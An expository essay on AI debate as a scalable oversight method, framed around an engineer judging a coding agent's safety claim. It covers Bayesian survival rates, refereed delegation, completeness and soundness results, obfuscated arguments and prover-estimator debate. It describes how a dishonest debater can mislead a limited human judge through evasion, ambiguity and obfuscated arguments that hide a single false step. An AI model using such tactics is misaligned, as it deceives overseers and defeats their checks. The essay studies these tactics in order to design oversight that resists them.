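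Lumer (2024), in *Rules for Epistemically Oriented Argumentative Dialogues*, argues that a dialogue aimed at truth needs rules about what the participants believe. His system, Disputation, requires them to assert only what they believe, to disclose any relevant weakness they know of in either side's case, and to agree once they consider a claim true and justified. They may not try to tire the other side out with objections they know can be answered. Rules that never mention belief can't require people to contribute what they know, so they can't make the best use of that knowledge. If both sides followed Lumer's rules, the challenger's continued doubt would give an onlooker strong reason to be wary of the claim, and agreement would give strong reason to accept it. But an onlooker can't see whether anyone is following the rules. Lumer also acknowledges that people who reveal their own weak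 points have to trust the others to do the same, and debaters who are rewarded for winning have little reason for such trust.

Even sincere agreement may be caused by something other than the argument. Popa (2024), in *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics*, examines a leading theory of how two people should resolve a disagreement by argument. Under the theory's stated conditions, a speaker has convinced a listener if the listener ends up accepting the claim, the reasons and the link between them. Popa points out that these conditions don't require the argument to have caused the change. The listener may have been won over by the speaker's charm or apparent authority. So when a challenger announces that it is now convinced, this doesn't show the engineer that the agent's reasons were good.

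### What a novice can learn by watching

The engineer is in a position like that of a juror hearing two expert witnesses. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no confidence in her own opinions about a subject can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He calls a statement esoteric if she can't check it herself, and exoteric if she can. Much of what experts say to one another is esoteric, including their claims about whether a piece of evidence supports a conclusion.

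Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument might justify a novice in accepting its conclusion. She has direct justification if she is justified in believing the premises and can see that they support the conclusion, which is rare for a novice. Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never offers one in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but she may infer that the first expert knows more about the subject, so that expert's conclusion is more likely to be true. Goldman calls such superiority in debate a non-conclusive indicator. Quick and smooth answers are an even weaker sign, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

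Indirect justification has to work differently when both debaters are copies of one AI model, as in the 2018 proposal. Neither copy has more expertise than the other, so the engineer can't take a better performance as a sign of greater expertise. She might infer instead that one side had the better case to argue, but that is useful only if true claims are in fact easier to defend in front of her. The debate format also aims to provide some direct justification by narrowing the dispute to an exoteric statement, such as what the program does when a laptop wakes up.

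*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that Goldman had very good reasons to have novices assess the experts rather than the issue itself, since experts are significantly better trained. As its title suggests, the paper is pessimistic about solving the novice/expert problem. This pessimism applies to the engineer to the extent that the debate gives her nothing she can check.

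Goldman also considers evidence from outside the dispute, such as a motive to mislead. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence of motive helps a novice who faces one interested expert and one disinterested one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks about the harder case where every expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the novice's. AI debate creates that case by design, since it rewards both debaters for winning, so the engineer can't use motive to discount just one of them.

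The engineer might also count supporters. Suppose she asks ten more copies of the coding agent and they all agree that the change is safe. Goldman shows why this may be worthless. A second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree 80 per cent of the time in both cases, the agreement adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but says Goldman's argument rests on a principle that isn't true in general and on an illegitimate assumption. Their dispute is about how to count further experts, but the engineer can also ask whether a challenger that conceded would have done so just as readily if the change had been broken.

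Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that only experts can assess now. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert who has often been right about such things must know something that the novice doesn't. However, many novices can't obtain the record. A juror, for example, can't leave court to look for it. Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed.

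### How much survival is worth

The same reasoning gives a way to say how far a defender's win supports a claim. Survival is evidence of truth only to the extent that true claims survive more often than false ones. Let p be the probability that the engineer gave the claim before the debate, t the share of true claims that survive such debates, and f the share of false claims that do. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the claim after it survives is

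p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose, using invented figures to illustrate the formula, that there are 2,000 claims like the agent's, half of them true, and that 95 per cent of the true ones (950) survive. If 60 per cent of the false ones (600) also survive, a surviving claim has a 61 per cent chance of being true (950 out of 1,550). The engineer began at 50 per cent, so she has learned very little from the debate. If only 5 per cent of the false claims (50) survive, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

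The table extends the illustration to claims that were likely or unlikely to begin with. In every case, 95 per cent of true claims survive.

| Share of false claims that survive | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| 20% | 35% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 68% | 95% | 99% |

In the top row, true and false claims survive equally often, so the debate gives the engineer no reason to change her confidence. A defender that always wins is no help to her, even when its claims are true. The right-hand column shows how easily she could credit a debate with confidence she already had. If she starts out 90 per cent confident, she can end up 93 per cent confident after a debate that more than half of all false claims would have survived.

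The same calculation can include the challenger's remaining doubt. Suppose that, among surviving claims, the challenger still doubts 30 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones, so its doubt is a real but unreliable warning. In the weak debate, where 950 true and 600 false claims survive, it doubts 285 true ones and 360 false ones. A claim it still doubts then has a 44 per cent chance of being true, compared with 73 per cent for a claim it accepts. In the strong debate, where only 50 false claims survive, it doubts 285 true ones and 30 false ones, so a claim it still doubts has a 90 per cent chance of being true.

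On these figures, the engineer has better reason to believe a claim the challenger doubts after the strong debate than one it accepts after the weak debate. The challenger's assent is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to accept a claim. She can ignore its doubt if it would express doubt about every claim, true or false, because training rewards it for attacking. She should give the doubt more weight when the challenger gains nothing by expressing it, and the most weight when the challenger gives a reason she can check.

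Whether an onlooker should accept the claim depends mostly on whether the debate would have exposed it to her if it were false, and that depends on her as well as on the debaters. With the same two debaters, a specialist in mail synchronisation might accept 5 per cent of false claims, while somebody who has never seen the code might accept 60 per cent. A beginner therefore can't use a specialist's record to judge how much to trust her own verdicts.

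She could estimate the rates from earlier changes whose effects are now known, as Goldman's novice does with eclipses, or have a colleague plant known faults and count how many survive debates that she judges. But old changes may contain unnoticed faults, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Either would make debate look more reliable than it is. If she starts at 50 per cent and puts f, the share of false claims that survive, at 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, she will be 95 per cent confident in a surviving claim when she should be 83 per cent confident.

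## When do the rules ensure that the truthful side wins?

The engineer can try to estimate from past cases how often false claims survive a debate. Computer scientists have looked for a stronger guarantee, through rules that let a competent challenger defeat any false claim in front of a judge who checks very little herself. The simplest of these rules settle disputes about the result of running a program.

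### One step out of 1,024

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) asked how someone with a weak computer can have powerful servers run a program for her when she trusts none of them. In their method, refereed delegation of computation, she gives the job to several servers and makes them argue about any difference in their results.

Suppose the coding agent and its challenger both run the same 1,024-step program, which replays a recorded day of mail traffic. They start from the same mailbox, but the agent reports that a certain message is gone at the end, and the challenger that it is still there. The engineer asks each of them for the state of the program (everything in its memory) after step 512. If the two states match, they must disagree about some step in the second half of the program. If the states differ, they must disagree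 about some step in the first half. She then asks for the state at the middle of that half, and so on.

Suppose the agent's replay went wrong at step 700 and stayed wrong. The engineer asks about steps 512 (the states match), 768 (they differ), 640 (match), 704 (differ), 672, 688 and 696 (match), 700 (differ), and 698 and 699 (match). After these ten questions she knows that the two agree on the state after step 699 and disagree on the state after step 700. She carries out step 700 herself, and the result shows who is wrong.

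The honest party wins because it has reported the true state every time. The state that both accept after step 699 is therefore correct, and running step 700 from it gives the honest party's result. A liar can influence where the search ends by choosing when to lie, but the search always ends at a step the liar got wrong. Doubling the length of the program adds only one question to the search.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a version in which the parties send a hash of each state instead of the state itself. A hash is a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two states with the same one. At the end, the referee asks one party, A, for the few memory entries that the disputed step uses, checks them against the agreed hash, and carries out the step. A wins if the result matches A's claim and loses otherwise.

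This last rule shows why at least one party has to be honest. When A loses, B wins without anyone checking B's final result, so if both were wrong, the winner is wrong too. The same assumption is needed when there is no dispute. According to *Specular* (2022), a client whose two servers agree accepts their result immediately, because she has assumed that one of them is honest and that they are not colluding. If both servers had the same fault and gave the same wrong answer, she would accept it.

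*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) considers it too strong to assume that at least one party is honest in a network of purely self-interested parties. But anyone with a suitable computer can be the honest party by running the program and reporting the result, and according to *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), one such party among several is enough. The method is also practical. The 2013 article includes a working prototype for Windows programs, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions a protocol of this family in commercial use that gives competing parties an incentive to be truthful.

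To decide whether the change to the mail program is safe, however, somebody has to judge what counts as a lost message and whether users would mind a short delay. The answer is therefore not the output of a program.

### Completeness and soundness

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives guarantees for disputes that depend on human judgement. It models the human as an oracle O that takes a short question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge's procedure V can ask O questions but cannot see how it reaches its answers.

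Let x be a claim. The rules prescribe a strategy A for the defender and a strategy B for the challenger, and V = 1 means that the defender wins. The rules have completeness c and soundness s, with c > 1/2 > s, if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** If x is true, then P[V = 1] ≥ c when A plays against any challenger whatever.
- **Soundness.** If x is false, then P[V = 1] ≤ s when any defender whatever plays against B.

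In the replay dispute, c is 1 and s is 0, because the honest side always wins. If the human's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the honest side may only win more often than not. That can be enough, since the players can repeat the debate and go by the majority. A side with a two-in-three chance of winning each debate wins a best-of-three series 74 per cent of the time, and wins longer series more often. This requires the human's errors to be independent, so repetition doesn't help against a mistake she makes every time.

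B is a single strategy that works against every defender. Under a weaker guarantee, every false defence could be beaten, but the reply needed may depend on the defence. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable and tractable when a single strategy like B exists.

Both conditions limit the survival rates that determine how strongly a win supports a claim. Completeness sets a minimum for t, the share of true claims that survive, provided the defender plays A. Soundness sets a maximum for f, the share of false claims that survive, provided the challenger plays B. The engineer mostly needs soundness, which depends on the skill of the challenger, the losing party when a claim survives.

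In this model, the "true" answer to x is whatever a long procedure would return if it consulted O at every point that called for judgement. So these rules can at best lead the engineer to the verdict she would have reached by checking everything herself. If she is wrong about the simple questions, the honest side will win with a wrong answer.

### What unlimited debaters could show a limited judge

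Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the question. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE.

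Problems in PSPACE can be written as formulas that alternate between "there exists" and "for all". Here is a small one, in which each letter stands for true or false:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The defender chooses x, the challenger chooses y, the defender chooses z, and the judge checks the three brackets. The last two brackets both hold exactly when y and z differ, so the defender wins by making x true and then giving z the opposite value from y. For example, if the challenger makes y false, the defender makes z true, and every bracket contains something true. The judge checks only one of the eight ways to fill in the letters, and she would still check only one if there were 300 letters.

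Now change the order, so that the defender has to choose z before seeing y:

There is an x and there is a z such that for every y, (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

This claim is false, because no single z differs from both values of y. Suppose the defender makes x and z true. The challenger can win by making y true, but loses if it carelessly makes y false. The judge then sees x true, y false and z true. These are the same values she saw when the claim was true, so she cannot tell from them whether the challenger had a better move.

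A judge who hears no statements can settle problems in P. With one statement from one debater, she can settle problems in NP, and each further alternation between "there exists" and "for all" lets her settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, she can settle problems in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, where repeated halving isolates a false claim just as it isolates a step in a program. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Asked how many there are up to 8, she correctly answers four, which leaves three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes that half. Alice now says there is one prime from 9 to 12, which leaves two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes those. She says there is one in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to name the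 prime. She names 15, and the judge divides it by three. Apart from that division, the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up.

To pick the right half each time, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. The best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits. For n = 200 that is about 2^100 steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and use it perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

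### Debaters with limited time

A debate that needs 40,000 years of honest work favours a liar in practice, since making up a number takes no time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to remove this advantage. It requires that the honest debater can win with not much more work than solving the problem outright, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than either debater, and the number of questions put to the human must stay fixed however long the computation is.

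The motivating example is an AI that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas in contracts have cost companies and governments millions, but reading every draft in full would take experts too long. In the proposed game, the AI writes out its reasoning that the contract does what the client wants, an opponent looks for a mistake in it, and the human rules on a small, fixed number of sentences.

The results cover problems whose solutions the human could verify herself, given a written argument and time to make a polynomial number of judgements. This class is NP with a human oracle, or the related class MA if the human's answers are partly random. The engineer's question is covered if the coding agent can write an argument of, say, 50,000 steps that she would accept after checking every step. An exact count of the primes up to an enormous number is not covered unless someone finds an argument short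 enough to write down.

One of the theorems covers a human who always answers a given question the same way. If a computation takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only a logarithmic factor more than the computation itself. The judge's work grows as S log T, and the number of questions to the human stays constant. The paper proves a separate theorem for human answers that vary at random, and the authors also formalised that proof in proof-checking software.

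These results depend on competition between provers. Computer scientists have long known how a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful, untrusted prover, but their main theorems apply only to problems with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems become false when the computation can query a black box, as it must if some steps depend on human judgement. Adding a second prover that gains by exposing the first one's errors makes efficient checking possible again.

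The debaters in this model can also consult O. In training, they predict what the human would answer, so only the judge's questions take up human time. A debater that predicts badly may attack a step the human finds acceptable and overlook one she would have rejected, and then it isn't playing the prescribed strategy. Bad predictions are a more serious problem after training, when the paper proposes to trust the defender's output without any human feedback, as long as the challenger points out no flaw.

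The guarantee also requires that the defender can write out its whole argument in checkable steps. The 2018 proposal was meant to settle harder questions, in which each claim rests on further claims that nobody has written down. On those questions, a challenger with limited time may suspect an error but be unable to find it.

### How much the judge has to read

Even when the human answers only a constant number of questions, the judge may have to read more than a constant amount, because she still has to find the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the total bits she must read from the question and the debate. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that always suffices for a correct verdict when the honest side plays well.

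The main technique is cross-examination. Take a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs. With 1,024 gates, the number takes ten bits, so she reads 13 bits in all. In the replay dispute, she needed ten rounds of questions to find the faulty step. Here Bob can name the faulty gate at once because Alice has written out every value.

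| Problem | Bits the judge must read |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on all n bits of the question | At least log n |
| A circuit of depth d computes the answer | At most d + 1 |
| A circuit of m gates computes the answer | At most log m + 3 |
| Any problem in PSPACE/poly | At most a constant times log n |

(Logarithms are to base 2. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, and PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each length of question.)

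The lower bound comes from counting the places the judge could look. Each bit she reads has two possible values, so it sends her to one of two places next. By reading k bits, she can reach at most about 2^k places across all the ways the debate might go. If all n bits of the question matter, she must be able to reach each of them, so k must be at least about log n. Even if she can choose at random where to look and may be wrong a third of the time, she still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

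The depth bound comes from a game in which the debaters move from the circuit's output to one of its inputs, taking turns choosing the direction. This game suits shallow circuits. For a circuit with about a million gates and a depth of 1,024, the bound is 1,025 bits, while cross-examination needs 23. For PSPACE/poly, Alice also writes out the calculation the judge would have made at the end of an ordinary debate, and Bob points to an error in it.

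Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This estimate is too low to hold in general, because the constant in the last row of the table depends on the problem. For a circuit with a trillion gates, their own bound is 43 queries. Both numbers are tiny compared with the circuit, but each query reads only one bit, so it isn't equivalent to a human judgement about mail software. They again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the bounds still hold when debaters have limited time or the judge consults human values, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

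### When the truthful answer loses

All of these results assume that the rules were chosen to suit the problem and that the debate is long enough. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask what happens when the debate may be too short. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every Nash equilibrium, meaning whenever neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

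They study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature and give an answer. They take turns revealing N features each, and cannot lie about them because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar. The judge begins with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on what the debaters reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

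If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With fewer turns than features, the truthful answer can lose. Suppose each of ten devices may have sent one command that switches a message between read and unread, and the judge thinks each is as likely to have sent it as not. The message began unread and seven devices sent the command, so it is now marked read. One debater truthfully answers that the probability of "read" is 100 per cent, and the other answers 50 per cent.

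With ten turns each, the truthful debater names all ten devices and wins. With five turns each, the two debaters together could still reveal everything, but the rival uses its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of each device. The judge learns about only five devices, and the other five could still change the result, so her estimate stays at 50 per cent. The rival wins without lying or making a mistake. Better players would not help, because under these rules both debaters do best by giving the uninformative answer of 50 per cent.

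The judge in the model updates on the features she sees but ignores who chose to show them. Suppose she must decide whether all 20 devices deleted a message, when each was 95 per cent likely to do so and all 20 did. With five turns each, one debater can show her five successes while the other talks about something else, and her estimate that all 20 deleted it rises only from 36 to 46 per cent. A real judge would notice that the other debater knew about all 20 devices and never named one that failed. Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of inference.

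### One debate between imperfect players

The theorems apply only when at least one side plays the prescribed or optimal strategy. Suppose the engineer uses rules with a soundness of 5 per cent, but her challenger plays the prescribed strategy on only 80 per cent of false claims and misses the flaw in the rest. In the worst case, 24 per cent of false claims then survive (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2). If she starts out 50 per cent confident in a claim, and 95 per cent of true claims survive, she should be 80 per cent confident in the claim if it survives, instead of the 95 per cent that a perfect challenger would justify.

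Better rules would barely improve this, because 20 per cent of false claims could still survive even with a soundness of zero. Repeating the debate doesn't help either if the same challenger misses the same flaws each time. A challenger that played well on 95 per cent of false claims would help much more. Even with the original soundness of 5 per cent, it would cut the share of false claims that survive to just under 10 per cent and justify a confidence of 91 per cent.

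The engineer can be confident that the challenger follows the strategy for the replayed day of mail traffic, because that only requires running a program and reporting the result. To follow it for the claim that the change is safe, the challenger has to notice the sleeping laptop. She can't work out from a theorem how often a particular AI system will do that, so somebody has to measure it.

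## What if the challenger suspects an error but cannot find it?

In the replay dispute, the search could find the one wrong step out of 1,024 because the honest party knew the program's true state at every step. A challenger often knows less. It may have excellent reasons to think a conclusion is false but no idea which of the thousand steps behind it is wrong, and under most rules it then loses.

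A team at OpenAI led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem while trying out the 2018 proposal on people.

### Debates about melting ice

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which both debaters understood a physics puzzle and the judge did not. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

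Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid giving definite answers. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one.

The team therefore had each debater support its answer with a few short claims. The other debater objected, and the next round dealt with a single objection. Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity, since a debater can't define every term when the whole argument has to fit in 250 characters. Suppose the coding agent says that laptops reload the message list "on waking". If the challenger shows that a laptop can wake for a few seconds without reloading anything, the agent can reply that it meant waking by the user. If the challenger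 had attacked that reading instead, the agent could have said it meant any waking.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. A liar must then either settle every detail in advance, which leaves a definite error to attack, or risk having its copies contradict each other. A human debater can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. The circuit-checking technique of the same name uses a similar idea, because Alice commits to the value of every gate before Bob picks one.

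Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. But it catches debaters who are vague or inconsistent, and a debater can be precise and consistent and still be wrong. If a debater commits to a thousand precise steps and doesn't know which one is false, questioning its copies won't reveal the error. Yet the team's rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

### A thousand plausible steps

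Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They also gave a method for building such arguments, which is easiest to follow in logic.

Let F be a false conclusion, such as "no deleted message ever reappears". The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can check and that is as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

- A.
- If A, then F.

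Exactly one of the two claims, "A" and "if A, then F", is false, and neither debater knows which. Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true.

The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks another uncheckable statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if it is true that B implies A, then A". Together these two claims imply A. After two rounds there are four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

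The version for ordinary debates is less artificial. At each step the debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest debater could plausibly make. The sub-claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough steps, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods to support its answer.

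The challenger can reply only that one of the claims is wrong and that it doesn't know which. But a dishonest challenger can make the same reply to an honest argument of 1,024 correct steps. Suppose the engineer starts at 50 per cent, checks one step at random and finds that it holds. A random step always holds in the honest argument and holds 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the obfuscated one, so by Bayes's rule her confidence rises to only 50.02 per cent. After 100 successful checks of different steps, it is 53 per cent. To reach 98 per cent she has to check 1,000 steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

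A challenger can be right that an argument contains an error and still lose because it cannot find the error. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The challenger has run the test, so it knows that one half of this argument is false. To pick out the false half every time, it would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a feasible amount of time.

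Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They could see no such difference in their physics debates. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were long too. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been filled in, and the debaters' probabilities for the claims at the bottom differed by at most four percentage points (about 100 per cent against 96). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim. But nobody had systematically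 asked other experts to look for the flaws, so these examples don't show how well hidden the flaws were.

The problem matters most for knowledge that comes from experience. An expert may be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar cases. An argument that a layperson could follow would be far longer than her own reasoning and might be organised differently, so her experience wouldn't help her find the bad step. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this difficulty by making the defender write out the whole argument. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human can judge may be too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

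Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. The later work builds on robustness.

### Stating a probability instead of naming a flaw

A challenger who knows only that one of 1,024 steps is false can still accurately say that each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Barnes and Christiano already allowed debaters to state probabilities, and scored them so that stating the true probability gives the best average result. They did this because giving the win to whoever assigned the higher probability to the actual outcome would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. Under that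 rule, the dishonest debater would win 98 times in 100.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game around such estimates. The defender, Alice, is the prover, and the challenger, Bob, is the estimator, who only assigns probabilities. Alice decides which sub-claim to pursue, a choice the challenger made in earlier games of this kind. She has to locate a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so he never has to locate the flaw in her argument.

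The game runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out "yes" with that probability, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. She breaks the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
5. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. After each one, a random draw marks the sub-claim true or false with that probability, and he may take the earlier draws into account.
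6. The referee works out whether the claim would hold if the draws were correct, and writes 1 if so and 0 if not. From this number it subtracts Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains the difference if she said "too low", loses it if she said "too high", and gets nothing if she said "about right". Bob gets the opposite.
7. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the players return to step 3 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
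8. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the random draws.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so the last round counts most. In that round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate supplies the facts for the human to judge. Like cross-examination, this stops Alice from tailoring the facts.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that deleted messages stay deleted, and Bob gives her claim a 40 per cent probability. Alice says that his figure is too low and offers three tests, any two of which would be enough to support the claim. If Bob gives each test a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the probability that at least two are sound is at least 85 per cent. That contradicts his 40 per cent, and Alice gains the difference. To stay consistent, he can give each test at most 60 per cent, and only if he assumes that failures always come in pairs. Alice then picks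 one of the tests and says that 60 per cent is too low. The engineer finds that the test is sound, and Alice gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the round that counts most, so Bob has only delayed his loss.

Now suppose Alice is lying and uses the obfuscated argument with one false step in 1,024. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it zero probability of being true, so she misses the small reward in step 2. When she splits the argument in half, he gives each half a 50 per cent chance of containing the error, then each quarter 25 per cent, and so on down to 1 in 1,024 for a single step. These probabilities are consistent, so on average she gains nothing from splitting the argument.

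At the bottom she can say that Bob is too doubtful about the step she has picked. She will nearly always be right, and then she gains 1/1,024. But one time in 1,024 she will have picked the false step, and she loses 1,023/1,024. Her average gain is

(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0.

She would have done better to answer truthfully and collect the reward in step 2. Bob's doubt affected the result even though he never found the false step.

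### When a true claim is too fragile

Bob could spread his doubt just as thinly over a true claim with 1,024 correct steps. Alice knows every step is right, but she can gain only 1/1,024 in the last round, whichever step she picks. Bob therefore loses almost nothing by denying the claim, and training would need about a thousand debates to detect the difference.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is stable, for parameters ε and ρ, if changing the probability of every sub-claim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ × ε. In the chain of 1,024 steps, a doubt of 1/1,024 about each step can turn the conclusion from certain to impossible, so ρ is about 1,024. In the argument from three tests, where Bob had to doubt each test by 40 points to doubt the conclusion by 60, ρ is 1.5. Scientists do a similar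 check when they combine many studies and then drop each one in turn to see whether the overall result changes.

The main theorem has two halves. A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the original version.

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can break a question into stable sub-claims and can answer all of them. On nearly all such questions, honest play earns her at least some amount v on average, however much computing power Bob has.
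- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with computing power comparable to hers who limits her average payoff to about s × v, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly.

An Alice who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly therefore earns at most about 80 per cent of what honest play would earn. If she chooses the most profitable strategy given that Bob will respond well, she answers almost every question correctly. The trainers can also check her average payoff, since a payoff well below v means that training hasn't succeeded.

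Only completeness requires stability. A fragile argument can't help a liar, but an honest defender who has no other argument may lose. This is the safer way to fail, since the engineer would rather reject a good change than accept a bad one. But Alice could know that a change is safe and still have no way to win when she defends it.

The soundness half of the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training still has to find him. The proof starts Bob with equal probabilities for every outcome and adjusts them whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the true answers. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, so Bob doesn't need much more computing power than Alice. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this construction.

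The construction also starts from a particular Alice, so a Bob who beats one lying strategy may fail against another. This arrangement is called a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou have since trained models on a version of the game. Alice also has to keep the number of sub-claims in each round small, because the proof's limit on Bob's size roughly quadruples with each additional sub-claim.

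### Letting the challenger reject a fragile argument

Li and colleagues published a simpler game for the same class of problems in 2026. The challenger can win outright by showing that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and no one states probabilities.

In one example, an AI agent named Alice has done research in the social sciences and says that one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, so she needs 50.

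Suppose Alice says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Even if Bob has no idea which ones are false, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false one.

If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one false entry is enough to overturn her conclusion. Checking one entry at random would find the error only one time in 50, and Bob could be certain of finding it only by checking all 50. Under these rules he doesn't have to find it, because he can win by pointing out how fragile the argument is.

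The table extends the example to other numbers of supporting papers. The last column gives the argument's sensitivity, ρ, which here is one divided by the chance of catching a lie.

| Papers said to support the assumption | False entries if it is unjustified | Chance that one random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | At least 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | At least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
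| 80 | At least 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | At least 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

A play of the game goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. Her list must imply her answer, or she loses.
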